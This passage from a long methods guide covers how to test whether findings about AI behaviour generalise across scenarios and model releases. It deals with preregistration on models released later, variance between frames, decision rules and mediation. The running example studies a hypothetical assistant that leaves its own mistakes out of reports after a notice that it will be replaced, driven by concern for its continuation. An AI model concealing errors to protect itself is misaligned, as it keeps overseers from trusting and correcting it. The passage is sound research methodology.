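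Another result in that paper does apply to small sets. If everything the researchers have learned from the holdout set fits into k yes-or-no answers, the error rate of their next test is at most 2ᵏ times its nominal level. Separate verdicts on five frames count as five answers and multiply the limit by 32, so the next test would have to use a level of about 0.16% to keep the error rate within 5%. If a custodian tells the researchers only whether all five frames passed, the limit doubles, and they can test one revised notice at 2.5%. This works only if the five frames are a random sample from a wider set and the test treats them as a random sample. The custodian would also have to withhold the individual results until the second test is over, and each further answer would double the limit again.

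## Holding out models, including models not yet released

Researchers can hold out models as well as frames, by registering the office experiment on one model and later sending the same prompts to another. New frames take work to write, whereas AI companies release new models every few weeks. But a model already on sale can't be hidden from a researcher the way outside writers can hide a hospital prompt, because anyone with an account can try the replacement notice on it within a minute. Even a researcher who avoids the model has probably read papers about it or heard from colleagues how it behaves.

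In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah propose testing on a model that is not yet available. Researchers finish their design on current models and may tune it as much as they like. They then register the plan and a rule for choosing among future models, and run the plan on the first release that satisfies the rule.

The rule must be precise enough for a stranger to decide whether a new release qualifies. Thomas and colleagues suggest naming the eligible model families and setting checkable limits, such as a price, a minimum benchmark score or a maximum share of unreadable replies. The plan should also cover what happens if a company starts a new family or drops an old one. For the replacement notice, the rule could select the first general conversational model that any of four named companies releases after registration, provided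 that the model writes readable reports about a week with no mistake and no notice. The check leaves out the mistake and the notice so that the researchers cannot use it to exclude models that don't show the effect.

How well an unreleased model protects a study depends on whether the researchers had access to it before registration. A model released six days after registration already existed inside the company, so staff and outside testers with early access may have used it. Researchers who did should say so in the plan. Researchers could also register many plans privately and publish only the one that succeeds. Registries make this harder. AsPredicted, for example, flags and blocks near-duplicate submissions.

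### The test of the protocol

Thomas and colleagues tried their protocol on two tasks in which they knew there was nothing to find. One was the classification of 100 peer reviews described earlier. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries, each pair from one person on two consecutive days, and said which day was lower in calories. In the fictional scenario for this task, a researcher wants to show that a diet introduced between the two days worked. No diet had actually been introduced, and the later day was lower in 50% of the 9,161 pairs in the full dataset and 49% of the 100 sampled pairs.

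The team ran 11 configurations on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. These included a plain prompt, prompts with worked examples, a prompt describing the diet or the AI detection as promising, several sampling settings, and batches of ten items. A configuration counted as a success for the dishonest researcher if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the later day in at least 53% of the pairs. For each success, the team checked whether the same configuration succeeded on the next model released.

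Successes usually failed to carry over, in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. Most of these cases come from the 14 models that were already available when the team registered its own plan on 25 March 2026. The first eligible model after that date was Grok 4.20, which xAI released six days later. Seven configurations had succeeded on GPT 5.4, the last model before registration, and six of them failed on Grok 4.20. GPT 5.4 was missing from the registered list of pilot models, but the result is similar with its predecessor, GPT 5.3 Chat. The published rates show five successes on that model, all of which would have failed on Grok 4.20.

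A cunning researcher might register the configuration with the highest rate on the latest model, or the one that had succeeded most often so far, rather than pick a successful one at random. At least 60% of such choices still failed on the next model. When the team considered one company's models at a time, at least 50% failed, though there were few cases.

Holding out models from a single company is riskier than holding out models from several. In the published rates, the prompt that described AI detection as promising reached the 3% threshold on all five OpenAI models from GPT 5 Chat to GPT 5.4, and on no other company's model. A researcher who registered that prompt for OpenAI models only could have "confirmed" her result four times in a row before it failed on GPT 5.5. A list of eligible models should therefore include models from several companies, and a plan could require a test on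 the first release from each of two companies.

A longer list also shortens the wait for the next release. For someone registering on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026, the median wait for the next of the study's models was 10.3 days and the mean was 14.5. The longest gap between releases was from 17 December to 4 February. If the list had included only OpenAI's models, the mean wait would have been about 38 days for someone registering between the first and last of those releases.

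Waiting for a newer model without registering anything would give less protection, because the researcher could still search for a configuration that works on it. Four of the six later models had at least one success.

### How much of the failure is chance

A configuration that reaches 53% on 100 diary pairs may have done so by chance. A model choosing at random would pick the later day at least 53 times in 100 about 31% of the time. A configuration that passed by chance would fail on 100 new pairs 69% of the time, even on the same model, which is close to the 73% failure rate on the next model. This calculation is only a rough guide, because the models did not choose at random and all saw the same 100 pairs, but it shows that the 73% means little without a comparison.

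The best comparison would be how often a false success fails when the same model judges new items. Thomas and colleagues report this for genuine effects but not for false ones. Their published rates allow a rougher comparison between successful configurations and configurations in general. The last column below was calculated from those rates for this report and is not a result from the paper.

| Test | Successes that failed on the next model | All usable results below the threshold |
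|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 17 of 23 (74%) | 174 of 197 (88%) |
| Food diaries | 32 of 44 (73%) | 140 of 184 (76%) |
| Registered run, both tasks | 6 of 7 (86%) | 17 of 22 on Grok 4.20 (77%) |

In the diary task, a configuration that had succeeded on one model succeeded on the next 27% of the time, compared with 24% for one that had not. An earlier success therefore predicted almost nothing, as one would expect if most successes were accidental. In the review task the figures were 26% and 10%, so some of the tuning carried over. The registered run contains too few cases to distinguish 86% from 77%.

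At temperature zero a model always picks its most likely next word, so narrowing the range of words it may sample from should barely matter. Yet the team counted the plain prompt with and without this restriction as separate configurations, and did the same for the batches. Each pair is practically a rerun on the same model and the same diaries. Fifteen diary successes had a usable result in the other setting of the pair, and five of them failed there. So some of the failures on new models would have occurred even if the model had not changed.

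The 53% threshold is also lenient. The paper notes that a one-sided test at the 5% level would require 59%. Only two of the 184 diary results reached 59%, both on Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, whereas chance alone would have produced about eight. By the usual standard, the diary task therefore contained hardly any false findings for the protocol to stop. The team chose 53% to make small shifts detectable, but detecting them requires more data. With 1,000 of the 9,161 available pairs, chance alone would reach 53% only about 3% of the time.

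The protocol is still useful because it stops the researcher from searching for a configuration that works on the model that provides the final result. If she could try all 11 configurations, she could get the diary result she wanted on 15 of the 18 models with usable replies, and the review result on 12 of 19. If she had to commit to one configuration that had worked on the previous model, her success rate would fall to 27% for the diary result and 26% for the review result. These figures measure the benefit better than the share of successes that failed to carry over, because they compare searching with committing.

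### When a real effect disappears

Thomas and colleagues also tested whether their protocol detects real effects, since a safeguard that rejected every finding would be useless. They resampled the diary pairs so that the later day really was lower in 55% to 95% of them. With these pairs, an effect that appeared on one model appeared on the next about as often as it reappeared when they measured the same model again.

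This is reassuring for studies that use a model to measure something in a text. The calorie difference is in the diaries, so any model that can estimate calories should find it. In a behavioural experiment, however, the effect is in the model. If the replacement notice makes one model hide its mistakes, its developer may have trained the next model to report mistakes whatever else is in the prompt. The new model would then not show the effect, even though the old one still does.

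Some effects disappear in newer models. Rudyk and Oertel (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, tested whether structured prompts, such as those with worked examples, help models write correct Python functions. Newer GPT models gained little from them or did worse, while Qwen models continued to benefit substantially. A team that had found the benefit on an older GPT model could have failed to find it on the next one, even though the original finding was correct.

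An effect that comes from a peculiar prompt can also disappear on a new model. *Spurious Prompts* (2026) reports a search for irrelevant prompts that steer a model's performance. Prompts that worked on OLMo-3-7B-Instruct generally had little effect on other models or benchmarks, though some kept part of their effect between two sets of mathematics problems. An effect that fails to appear on a new model could therefore have come from peculiar wording, or it could be real but specific to the original model.

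A new model's settings can also hide an effect. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) gave Qwen3.5-9B extra training on medical advice, a varying share of which was subtly harmful, and measured how often the model's answers were self-interested or complied with harmful requests. When the model reasoned before answering, its behaviour looked no different from that of a model trained on correct advice, even when three quarters of the advice was harmful, and the change became visible only at 90%. With reasoning switched off, the same trained model behaved steadily worse as the harmful share rose. If the office researchers' first model answers directly and the next one reasons by default, they should test the new one both ways where the provider allows it. The plan has to state which setting counts for the verdict.

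### Crossing models with frames

Testing a new model also leaves the frame unchanged. Bose found effects that appear only when the prompt names the experiment. If the office prompt accidentally revealed the hypothesis, every new model that detected the hint might show the expected effect. Repeated successes on new models would then reflect the same flaw in the prompt.

*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a paper on using language models in psychology, distinguishes generalisation across prompts, tasks, model families and model versions, and notes that researchers rarely test even the first. Held-out frames and held-out models each cover part of this list, and researchers can combine them.

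| | Current model | Model released after registration |
|---|---|---|
| **Office frame** | Does the notice work where the researchers developed it? | Does it work on a model they could not tune to? A flaw in the office prompt would remain. |
| **Held-out frames** | Does it work in scenarios they did not tune to? A peculiarity of the model would remain. | Does it work when both have changed? |

The other three cells don't reliably predict the result in the bottom right cell, so it has to be tested directly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the current model shows an effect of 12 points in the office and an average of 8 in the other five frames, and that the new model shows 11 points in the office. These results suggest that the effect generalises across both frames and models, but the new model might still show only 1 point in the other frames, for instance if its developers had trained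 it to be more careful in hospitals and warehouses than with office email.

The researchers should put all four cells in the plan at the start. They complete the first column in the order described earlier, then run all six frames on the new model in one batch, which takes another 24,000 calls. Both columns should use the same frames, because otherwise a difference between the columns could come from the frames. If the researchers revise the notice after the first column, they will again need new frames.

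Researchers should also compare the sizes of the effects, not just the verdicts. Under the office plan, an observed effect of 9 points on the current model would support the hypothesis, and one of 7 points on the new model would be inconclusive. These different verdicts would be weak evidence that the effect failed to carry over, because the estimates differ by only 2 points and the standard error of that difference is √2 × 1.58 = 2.2 points. The estimates would have to be about 4.4 points apart to show that the models differ.

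### Models that change or disappear

The comparison between columns also assumes that the current model does not change. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) calls such changes the versioning problem. One of its examples is a test of whether numbers are prime, on which the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by as much as 60% from March to June 2023. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tracked GPT models' predictions for 18 months and found that an update in November 2024 noticeably changed their accuracy within a day.

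The dated model name in the office plan prevents some of these changes. According to *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025), such changes can affect prompts and safety filters as well as the weights. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that results through the programming interface changed greatly between mid-August and early October. It also found large differences between ChatGPT's chat interface and the programming interface for the same model, although OpenAI presents the two as identical or nearly so. A finding about the office assistant may therefore not apply to the chat product that an office worker uses.

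The office team can catch such changes by rerunning the old model on the day it tests the new one, just as it reran the old model when opening the secondary frames. Comparing two samples from one unchanged model, which Kaplan calls a null test, shows how much difference to expect from noise alone. If the old model's effect had fallen from 12 points to 5 in the meantime, a similarly small effect on the new model would be little evidence that the two models differ.

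*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct test for a downloadable model that a company hosts. It looks for replies that would be unusually improbable if they came from the advertised model. With a few hundred requests, the test can detect substitution when another model produces 10% of the replies, and it stayed within its false-alarm limit for all 26 ordinary honest services. It costs a few cents and takes a few minutes of computing.

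Running a downloaded copy avoids the problem, as long as the researchers keep the file and record the software and hardware. With a hosted model, they may later be unable to repeat the experiment. Michaelov and colleagues note that neither version of GPT-3.5 in the prime-number comparison is still available, so nobody can replicate research on them. They still consider a closed model sufficient for an existence proof. A well-documented experiment could establish that at least one model hid its mistakes after a replacement notice, even if the company later withdrew that model. For a comparison with future models, a downloadable model is safer for the first column.

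### Two substitutions in a registered study

A provider may withdraw a model between registration and data collection, as happened to Fukui (2026) in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*. In his simulations, ten AI agents live in a residential facility where the authorities become increasingly coercive. Some agents are instructed to refuse harmful demands and protect the vulnerable. Fukui scored each conversation on an index that rises with sexual content and private monologue and falls with protective speech. On Llama 3.3 70B, giving all ten agents the instruction lowered the index in English but raised it in Japanese, which he calls alignment backfire. Fukui describes all four studies as preregistered in the abstract, but in the methods section he calls the first, in which the backfire appeared, exploratory.

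The fourth study tested whether the pattern would hold in other models. Fukui had registered Qwen 2.5 72B as one of them, but the provider discontinued access. He replaced it with Qwen3-235B-A22B, which failed a pilot check, and then with Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, which passed. He recorded both changes in the public registry before collecting the main data. (GPT-4o-mini, the other model in the study, passed the same check.)

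The first substitution was unavoidable, but the second is open to question. To pass the check, a model had to produce more than 1.2 times as much protective speech with the instruction as without it. Protective speech is one of the three components of the index, so the check favoured models on which the instruction would appear to work. The equivalent in the office study would be rejecting a new model because the notice did not increase its omissions.

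Passing the pilot, which had only three runs per condition, did little to predict the main results. In the main study, with ten runs per condition, neither model met the criterion in either language, and the instruction reduced protective speech by about a quarter on GPT-4o-mini in Japanese. Researchers could avoid this kind of screening by naming substitute models in order of preference in their plan and testing only whether those models can complete the task.

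In English, the instruction lowered the index on both new models, as it had on Llama, though the result for Qwen was not statistically significant. Neither model showed the backfire in Japanese. Fukui concludes that the backfire is specific to Llama, which is plausible, but the evidence is thin. He estimates that the study had about a 72% chance of detecting an effect of roughly the original size. The study also lowered the temperature from 0.9 to 0.7 when it changed models, and a few more Llama runs at 0.7 would have helped to separate the effects of the two changes.

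Adding models could not resolve a problem in the frame itself. The safety instruction was in English even when the agents spoke Japanese, and Fukui acknowledges that this mismatch may have caused the backfire on Llama. Both new models received the same English text. Testing the explanation would require giving Llama the instruction in Japanese with nothing else changed, which none of the four studies did.

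## Measuring whether an effect holds across frames

Once all the frames are open, the researchers have one estimated effect per frame and have to decide what these estimates imply for frames they never ran. They can't infer this from a single frame, however many runs it contains.

Yarkoni, in *The generalizability crisis* (2022), discusses a psychology study from 2014 that repeated an eyewitness experiment at 31 sites with more than 2,000 participants. Everyone watched the same video of a crime. Some participants then described the culprit in words, while others listed countries and capitals. In one of the two versions tested, those who had described the culprit were worse at recognising him afterwards, and the organisers called the effect robust. Yarkoni objects that the data support only a claim about one video, one face and one line-up. When he added an assumed variance between videos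 to the statistical model, a value smaller than the measured variance between sites was enough to make the interval for the effect include zero.

He had to assume a value for how much videos differ because it can't be estimated from one video. In his view, Clark's objection about words applies to everything researchers hold constant but intend to generalise over, such as tasks, instructions and experimenters. The standard analysis in effect assumes that none of these makes any difference.

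A reply in the same journal, *We need to be braver about the generalizability crisis* (2022), argues that this is too pessimistic and recommends incremental steps and meta-analysis, the statistical combination of separate studies. Researchers can take such a step with held-out frames by treating each frame as a small study and estimating how much the results vary across frames.

### The variance of an average over frames

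Suppose the team runs the replacement notice in k held-out frames, with n runs per condition in each, and averages the k effects. Each estimate differs from the overall average for two reasons. The true effect in that frame has its own deviation, with variance τ², and the finite number of runs adds sampling noise, with variance σ²/n. If the frames are independent, the variance of the average is

τ²/k + σ²/(kn)

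Here τ covers both the frame-specific and the wording-specific parts of the earlier decomposition, because every frame has its own newly written notice.

In an invented example, true effects vary between frames with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the sampling error in one frame is 5 points, as it would be with 200 runs per condition and omission rates near 50%.

| Design | Total runs per condition | Standard error of the average |
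|---|---|---|
| One frame | 200 | √(100 + 25) = 11.2 points |
| One frame, ten times the runs | 2,000 | √(100 + 2.5) = 10.1 points |
| Six frames | 1,200 | √(125/6) = 4.6 points |

Six frames give less than half the error of the large single-frame study, with 40% fewer runs. With a single frame, the error can't fall below 10 points, however many runs are added. If the total number of runs, kn, is fixed, the second term of the formula is fixed too, so adding frames always reduces the error. Sixty frames with 20 runs per condition each would have an error of 2.4 points, but researchers would have to write sixty frames, and the results for individual frames would be too noisy to interpret.

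Sampling noise also inflates the apparent differences between frames. The variance of the observed effects estimates τ² + σ²/n, so researchers have to subtract the sampling variance, σ²/n, to estimate τ². *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that studies that take one reply per prompt can mistake sampling noise for an effect of the prompt.

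Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, generalises the formula to include variance from other parts of an experiment. Each source's contribution shrinks only when the study averages over more levels of that source, so adding prompts doesn't reduce the variance between judges. A conventional confidence interval counts only the variation between test items, so it becomes less reliable as the dataset grows, because it narrows while the other errors stay the same size. In Messing's simulations, the share of nominal 95% intervals that contained the true value fell as the number of items rose.

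The choice of judge model can contribute more variance than the wording of the prompt. In Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark, prompt wording contributed less than 0.5% of the variance, while the choice among three judge models contributed 43.8% and the judges' disagreements about particular items another 16.7%. His prompts were variants of the same task, so the low figure for wording is weak evidence about new scenarios. The plan for the replacement notice uses one judge in every frame, and adding frames would not average out that judge's errors. Most of the error cancels in the difference between conditions if the judge is equally lenient in both, but not if the notice makes the model write vaguer reports and the judge scores vagueness as an admission. Messing recommends a small pilot that combines all the factors to find out which need more levels. The office team could run one on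 its development frames.

### The average effect and the effect in the next frame

Suppose the six held-out frames in the table show an average effect of 12 points, with a standard error of 4.6. The team has estimated the spread from only six values, so the interval uses the t-distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, which replaces the usual multiplier of 1.96 with 2.57. The 95% interval for the average is 12 ± 2.57 × 4.6, or about 0 to 24 points.

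The interval for the true effect in a new frame is much wider, because that frame will have its own deviation from the average. The error combines the spread of 10 points with the uncertainty of the average, √(100 + 20.8) = 11.0 points. The interval is 12 ± 2.57 × 11.0, or about −16 to 40. (This is an approximation, since it treats the estimated spread as if it came directly from six noiseless effects.)

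The same data therefore barely support the claim that the notice raises omissions on average across such workplaces, and they don't show whether it would raise or lower them in the next one. The average might be enough for a regulator concerned with thousands of workplaces, but a hospital that wants to know about its own rota assistant needs the wider interval.

Adding frames makes the estimate of the average effect more precise but doesn't reduce the variation between frames. Even with unlimited frames, the interval for the effect in a new frame would run from about −8 to 32. If the true effects follow a normal distribution, the notice would reduce omissions in about one frame in nine.

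Both intervals treat the frames as a random sample, so they are only loosely justified when the researchers invented the frames. The average should exclude the office frame either way. If its tuned notice adds 9 points, as in the earlier example, including the office as one of six frames would raise the average by 1.5 points.

### What counts as one observation

In the formula, k must be the number of units that vary independently, which is often far smaller than the number of rows in the data file. Bae (2026), in *Phantom Paradoxes*, chose such a unit for a set of logic puzzles. In each puzzle, several statements refer to one another's truth in a circle, but exactly one combination of true and false values satisfies them all. The models had to say whether one statement was true, false or undetermined, or whether the whole set was inconsistent, and "inconsistent" was always wrong. Each puzzle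 had a twin with the same correct answer, in which fixed values replaced the references that closed the circle.

Bae gave 56 such pairs, each in two wordings, to four models. This produced 448 comparisons, but the eight from each pair share one logical structure. His plan, fixed before the main study produced any responses, therefore treated each pair, or puzzle family, as the unit of analysis. He averaged the eight differences within each family and tested the resulting 56 numbers. If circularity made no difference, each number would be as likely to be positive as negative. He therefore flipped their signs at random 100,000 times and counted how often the average was at least as far from zero as the observed average. For the confidence interval, he redrew 56 families with replacement 10,000 times. The models called the circular puzzles inconsistent 31.0 points more often than their twins,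 with an interval from 25.9 to 36.2.

The width of that interval implies a standard deviation of about 20 points between families. The corresponding interval for one new family, averaged over the same wordings and models, would run from roughly −9 to 71. Part of that spread is noise, because each family contributes only eight pairs of answers. Individual answers were also unstable. Only 175 of 256 stayed the same when Bae later reran some puzzles one at a time rather than in batches, though the average difference barely changed.

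The family is the right unit for a claim about new puzzles, but not about new models. The difference was 57.1 points for Gemma-2-9B, 43.8 for Llama-3.3-70B, and 11.6 for both Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen3-VL-8B. With the four models as the sample, the average is still 31.0 points, but the interval becomes −6 to 68. Bae's statistics are correct for the four models he tested, but in his subtitle he generalises to all language models, although he concedes that closed or reasoning-specialised models may behave differently. Messing treats models as fixed because researchers usually choose them on purpose and do not want to generalise to a population of models.

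Bae also uses a smaller set of natural-language puzzles with 16 wordings. He notes that these are not 16 independent logical structures and presents the result only as converging evidence. The office team should count frames the same way. Five workplaces with three paraphrases of the notice each are five frames, even if the data file contains 60,000 reports.

### Choosing a decision rule

Holm's correction gives a separate result for each frame. A claim about the frames together needs another rule, and different rules can give different answers. The table shows what several rules give for the invented results from the earlier section, where the effect was 12 points in the office frame and 11.0, 9.5, 9.0, 8.4 and 3.0 points in the secondary frames.

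| Rule | Result in the five frames | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The average effect is above zero | 8.2 points, interval 4.4 to 12.0 | Supported |
| The average effect is above 5 points | The same interval | Inconclusive |
| Every frame passes the 5-point test | The hospital fails | Not supported |
| Every frame has the right sign | Five of five | Supported |
| Each effect is within 5 points of the office effect | Only the travel desk qualifies | Not supported |

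A team that chose its rule after seeing these numbers could report either a success or a failure, so the rule belongs in the locked plan.

Averaging uses the size of every effect and allows for an exception, but it can also hide one. With only five frames, a strong reversal in the hospital frame would widen the interval and probably prevent a positive verdict, but with fifty frames it would barely change the result. For the five results above, the interval for a new frame runs from about 0 to 16 points.

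Counting signs requires fewer assumptions about how the effects are distributed. If the notice were as likely to lower omissions as to raise them in each frame, all five effects would be positive with a probability of 1/32, or 3%, and four or more would be positive with a probability of 6/32, or 19%. A five-frame study therefore cannot allow an exception at the usual 5% level. Allowing one takes eight frames, because at least seven of eight effects would have the predicted sign by chance only 3.5% of the time. A count also gives an effect of half a point the same weight as one of 30 points. These probabilities assume that the frames are independent, and a shared author can make them less so.

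#### The rule that every cell must pass

Cacioli (2026), in *Repetition Without Exclusivity*, registered a strict rule for a study of small language models trained on speech addressed to children. Young children who hear a new word tend to assume that it names an object they don't have a word for yet, and Cacioli looked for a related tendency in the models. The test text mentions two objects, such as a ball and a cup, and calls one of them a ball. A model with the tendency should become less likely to call the next object a ball. In a pilot, the model became more likely to do so, as if it were just repeating the word.

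Cacioli predicted that this repetition would appear in every cell of a three-by-three grid of model sizes and training lengths, and trained five models per cell. All nine cells passed, with 85% to 100% of the tests in the predicted direction. The cells vary the model, but the same rule would work for frames.

Another prediction was that the effect would grow with each repetition of the word in more than half of the tests in every cell. Eight of the nine cells met this requirement. In the ninth, the largest models with the longest training, the effect grew steadily in 12 of 25 tests, one short of a majority. Cacioli calls the hypothesis "partially confirmed", but it failed by the registered criterion, which required all nine cells. The general trend was still upwards and statistically significant in every cell. A team that wants to be able to claim partial success should define it in the plan.

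The effect can also vary greatly in size even when all nine verdicts are "pass". In the largest models, naming the object multiplied the probability of the repeated word by about 3.3 on average after five passes through the training text, but by only about 1.8 after twenty. Cacioli reports this weakening in a separate exploratory analysis.

The study's p-values, some as small as 10⁻³⁰, overstate the evidence. The calculation counts each cell as 100 independent tests, but each cell consists of 20 items run on five models that learned from the same text. The 20 items are ten pairs of nouns, each used in both directions. If ten independent pairs all agreed, the p-value would be about 0.001, which would still be convincing.

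#### Showing that two effects are similar

To claim that the notice works about as well elsewhere as in the office, a team needs an equivalence test. Like the five-point rule in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, this test requires the whole interval for the difference to lie within a margin fixed in advance, here also 5 points. By convention, the interval is 90%, which corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level.

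With 2,000 runs per condition in each frame, that interval extends 3.7 points either side of the observed difference. The travel desk's effect is 1 point below the office's, so its interval runs from −2.7 to 4.7 and it counts as equivalent. The school's is 2.5 points below, and its interval reaches 6.2, so the result is inconclusive. The hospital's interval runs from 5.3 to 12.7, so its effect is smaller by more than the margin. In this study, two observed effects must be within 1.3 points of each other to count as equivalent. A team that wants to test for equivalence therefore needs many more runs per frame, and if it tuned the notice in the office frame, it should expect the effect there to differ from the other frames.

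### Predicting one frame from the others

Another way to measure generalisation is to learn a pattern in some frames and test how well it predicts behaviour in a new one. Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, do this for decisions about money. They divide each situation into x, the features that determine the payoffs, and z, everything else about the presentation. In a game where one player offers another a share of some money, x includes the amount and what happens after a refusal, and z includes whether the prompt calls a player "Employee 47" or "Player A". Behaviour is portable if x is the only part of the situation that affects it.

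The measurement has five steps.

1. For each game, Dong and colleagues prepare 40 stories with the same rules and possible actions, which ChatGPT wrote by adapting a basic version.
2. They draw the amounts and probabilities at random, insert them into the stories, and record the model's choices over repeated runs.
3. They choose some stories as sources and hold out another as the target. A linear regression on the source data predicts the model's choice from x alone. A second regression does the same with part of the target's own data.
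4. Both regressions predict the remaining choices in the target story. If behaviour is portable, they should make the same predictions, apart from estimation error.
5. The researchers sort the predictions into up to 20 bins and pair each with the choice that the model actually made. They then compare how often each combination of bin and choice occurs under the two regressions. Half the sum of the absolute differences is the *total variation distance*.

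The distance is 0 if the two sets of pairs have the same distribution and 1 if they share no pairs. If 30 of 100 cases moved into bins that would otherwise have been empty, and the rest stayed put, the distance would be 0.30. For any score between 0 and 1 that depends only on the binned prediction and the choice, the average scores of the two regressions can differ by at most this distance.

The main results cover seven games and four models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Gemma-3-12B and GPT-4.1-nano. The average distance was 0.349, but it varied greatly between games.

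| Game | What the model decides | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery choice | Which of two gambles to take | 0.052 |
| Beauty contest | A number, aiming for a given multiple of the group's average | About 0.20 |
| Normal form | One of two strategies in a table of payoffs | About 0.20 |
| Public goods | How much to pay into a shared pot | 0.464 |
| Ultimatum | How much to offer a partner who can refuse | 0.480 |
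| Dictator | How much to give a person who has no say | 0.525 |
| Trust | How much to send to a partner who may return some of it | 0.525 |

The four models' average distances ranged from 0.308 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.437 for Gemma-3-12B. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the overall average from 0.373 to 0.326, but the effect varied by game, from an 80% reduction in the normal-form game to a 21% increase in the ultimatum game. A fifth model, DeepSeek-R1, which reasons by default, was tested on only three games. It scored 0.049 in lottery choice, 0.129 in the beauty contest and 0.049 in normal form, close to the best of the other models in each game. These are small or older models, so the results may not describe current ones.

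#### How large the failure is

Dong and colleagues also compare the typical size of the two regressions' prediction errors, a more familiar measure on which the failure looks less serious than the average of 0.349 suggests. Without step-by-step reasoning, the regression from the source stories had errors only about 3% larger than those of the target's own regression, and with step-by-step reasoning they were about 1% larger.

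The two measures differ because total variation distance depends on whether predictions fall into the same bin, not on how far apart they are. If one regression predicts gifts of 100 to 101 dollars and the other predicts gifts of 102 to 103, the distance can be 1 although the predictions are almost the same. Small estimation errors can also move predictions into different bins, so the distance would probably be above zero even if the story made no difference. Splitting the data from one story in half and measuring the distance between regressions on the two halves would provide a baseline. More flexible prediction methods gave larger distances, up to 0.611 for a random forest (an average over many decision trees), while their prediction errors still grew by only about 2%. Dong and colleagues conclude that these methods often reveal larger differences between the stories, but less stable estimates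 could produce the same pattern.

Dong and colleagues found further evidence that the story matters by adding its identity to a regression of choices on payoffs. In new data, this explained an additional 7.6 percentage points of the variation in choices on average without step-by-step reasoning, and 3.4 points with it. The models' behaviour therefore depends on the presentation, but less than 0.349 suggests.

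For the replacement notice, it is simpler to predict each frame's effect from the average of the other frames and report the error in points than to use total variation distance. For the five invented results, the average error is 2.6 points. The largest error is 6.5 points, for the hospital, where the other four frames average 9.5 points and the observed effect is 3.0. Total variation distance would be a poor choice because the only x in that experiment is which notice the prompt contains, so each regression makes two predictions, one omission rate for each notice. If the source frames gave 30% and 42%, and the target frame gave 31% and 43%, the distance could be 1, although the effect is 12 points in both cases.

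### From non-portability to misalignment

Dong and colleagues go further and conclude from such gaps that a model with non-portable behaviour cannot be aligned in all the situations they compared. They call a model aligned if it always chooses what is best for a human evaluator. They assume that the evaluator's payoff depends only on x and that there is exactly one best way to behave for each x. An aligned model therefore behaves identically in any two stories with the same x, so a model that behaves differently must be choosing something worse in at least one of them.

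The proof is valid, but both premises are doubtful for these games. If several actions are equally good, a model can vary between them without any loss to the evaluator. Dong and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that alignment in terms of payoffs requires identical behaviour only if the best option is unique or some fixed rule breaks ties. In the dictator game, it is hard to say why giving away 30% of the money should be the only right choice.

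The stories may also change relevant features. In one version of the dictator game, the money is a surprise performance bonus, and in another it is what remains of a project's budget. In the ultimatum game, the players share either a research grant or the advance for a book they wrote together. The payoffs are the same, but many people would consider a different division fair in each case. An evaluator who shares those views would want the model to respond to the story. The distances were largest in the games where fairness and trust matter, and smallest in the choice between two gambles, where the story gives little reason to choose differently. This pattern would appear if the models were following social norms, but also if irrelevant details were affecting their choices.

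The same problem affects the replacement notice, whose frames deliberately differ in their stakes. A model that always reports an unstaffed night shift but sometimes leaves out a wrong delivery date may be sensibly distinguishing serious mistakes from trivial ones. Its tendency to leave out mistakes does not generalise to the hospital, which is better for the patients. An assistant that concealed its mistakes in every workplace would behave worse, even though its effect would generalise fully.

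## What held-out frames can show about a pathway

If the replacement notice increases omissions in the office frame and in most of the secondary frames, the researchers have good evidence for two claims. The *effect claim* is that the notice changes how often the model leaves out its mistake. The *generalisation claim* is that it also does so in frames that played no part in the design. The *pathway claim*, which goes further, is that the notice works through a mediator, the model's stated concern about its continuation.

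Success in new frames does not show that the effect comes from concern, because every frame contains a version of the same notice, which may also affect the model in other ways. For example, an alarming message that distracts the model from a wrong delivery date could also distract it from a miscounted pallet. Even fifty successful frames would rule out only explanations specific to the office frame, such as its tuned wording, and would not distinguish distraction from concern.

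### Four possible results in a new frame

The researchers learn more if they also measure the mediator in each frame. In the example, a judge model could read the reasoning that the tested model writes before its report, and record whether the tested model states concern about its own continuation. Concern that appears only after the report can't have caused the omission. In each frame, the notice may raise stated concern, omissions, both or neither.

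| Stated concern | Omissions | What the result supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rise | Both changes generalise | Whether concern causes the omissions or only accompanies them |
| Does not rise | Rise | The effect generalises, and here it does not need stated concern | Whether the judge missed concern in an unusual form |
| Rises | Do not rise | The notice still produces concern, but concern is not enough to produce omissions here | Whether this mistake is too serious to leave out |
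| Does not rise | Do not rise | Neither change generalises, though the pathway could still be right | Whether the model took any account of the notice |

"Does not rise" means here that the interval excludes any increase large enough to matter. An imprecise estimate fits none of the rows.

A rise in omissions without a rise in stated concern would weaken the pathway claim most. Suppose the notice raises omissions in the warehouse by 9 points, while the model states concern in 2% of runs under either notice. Something other than stated concern must be producing the extra omissions, and it may well be producing omissions in the office too. If neither omissions nor stated concern changes, the result agrees with the pathway, since without concern there should be no extra omissions. But it supports the pathway only if the researchers predicted it for that frame. Otherwise, the model overlooking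 the notice would explain the result equally well.

### Direct and indirect effects

Mediation analysis divides an effect into a part that runs through the mediator and a part that does not. Let t be 1 for the replacement notice and 0 for the calendar notice. M(t) records whether the model would state concern under notice t. Y(t, m) records whether it would omit the error if it received notice t and its stated concern had the value m. With E for the average over runs, the total effect is

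E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

It is the sum of two parts:

indirect effect = E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(1, M(0))]

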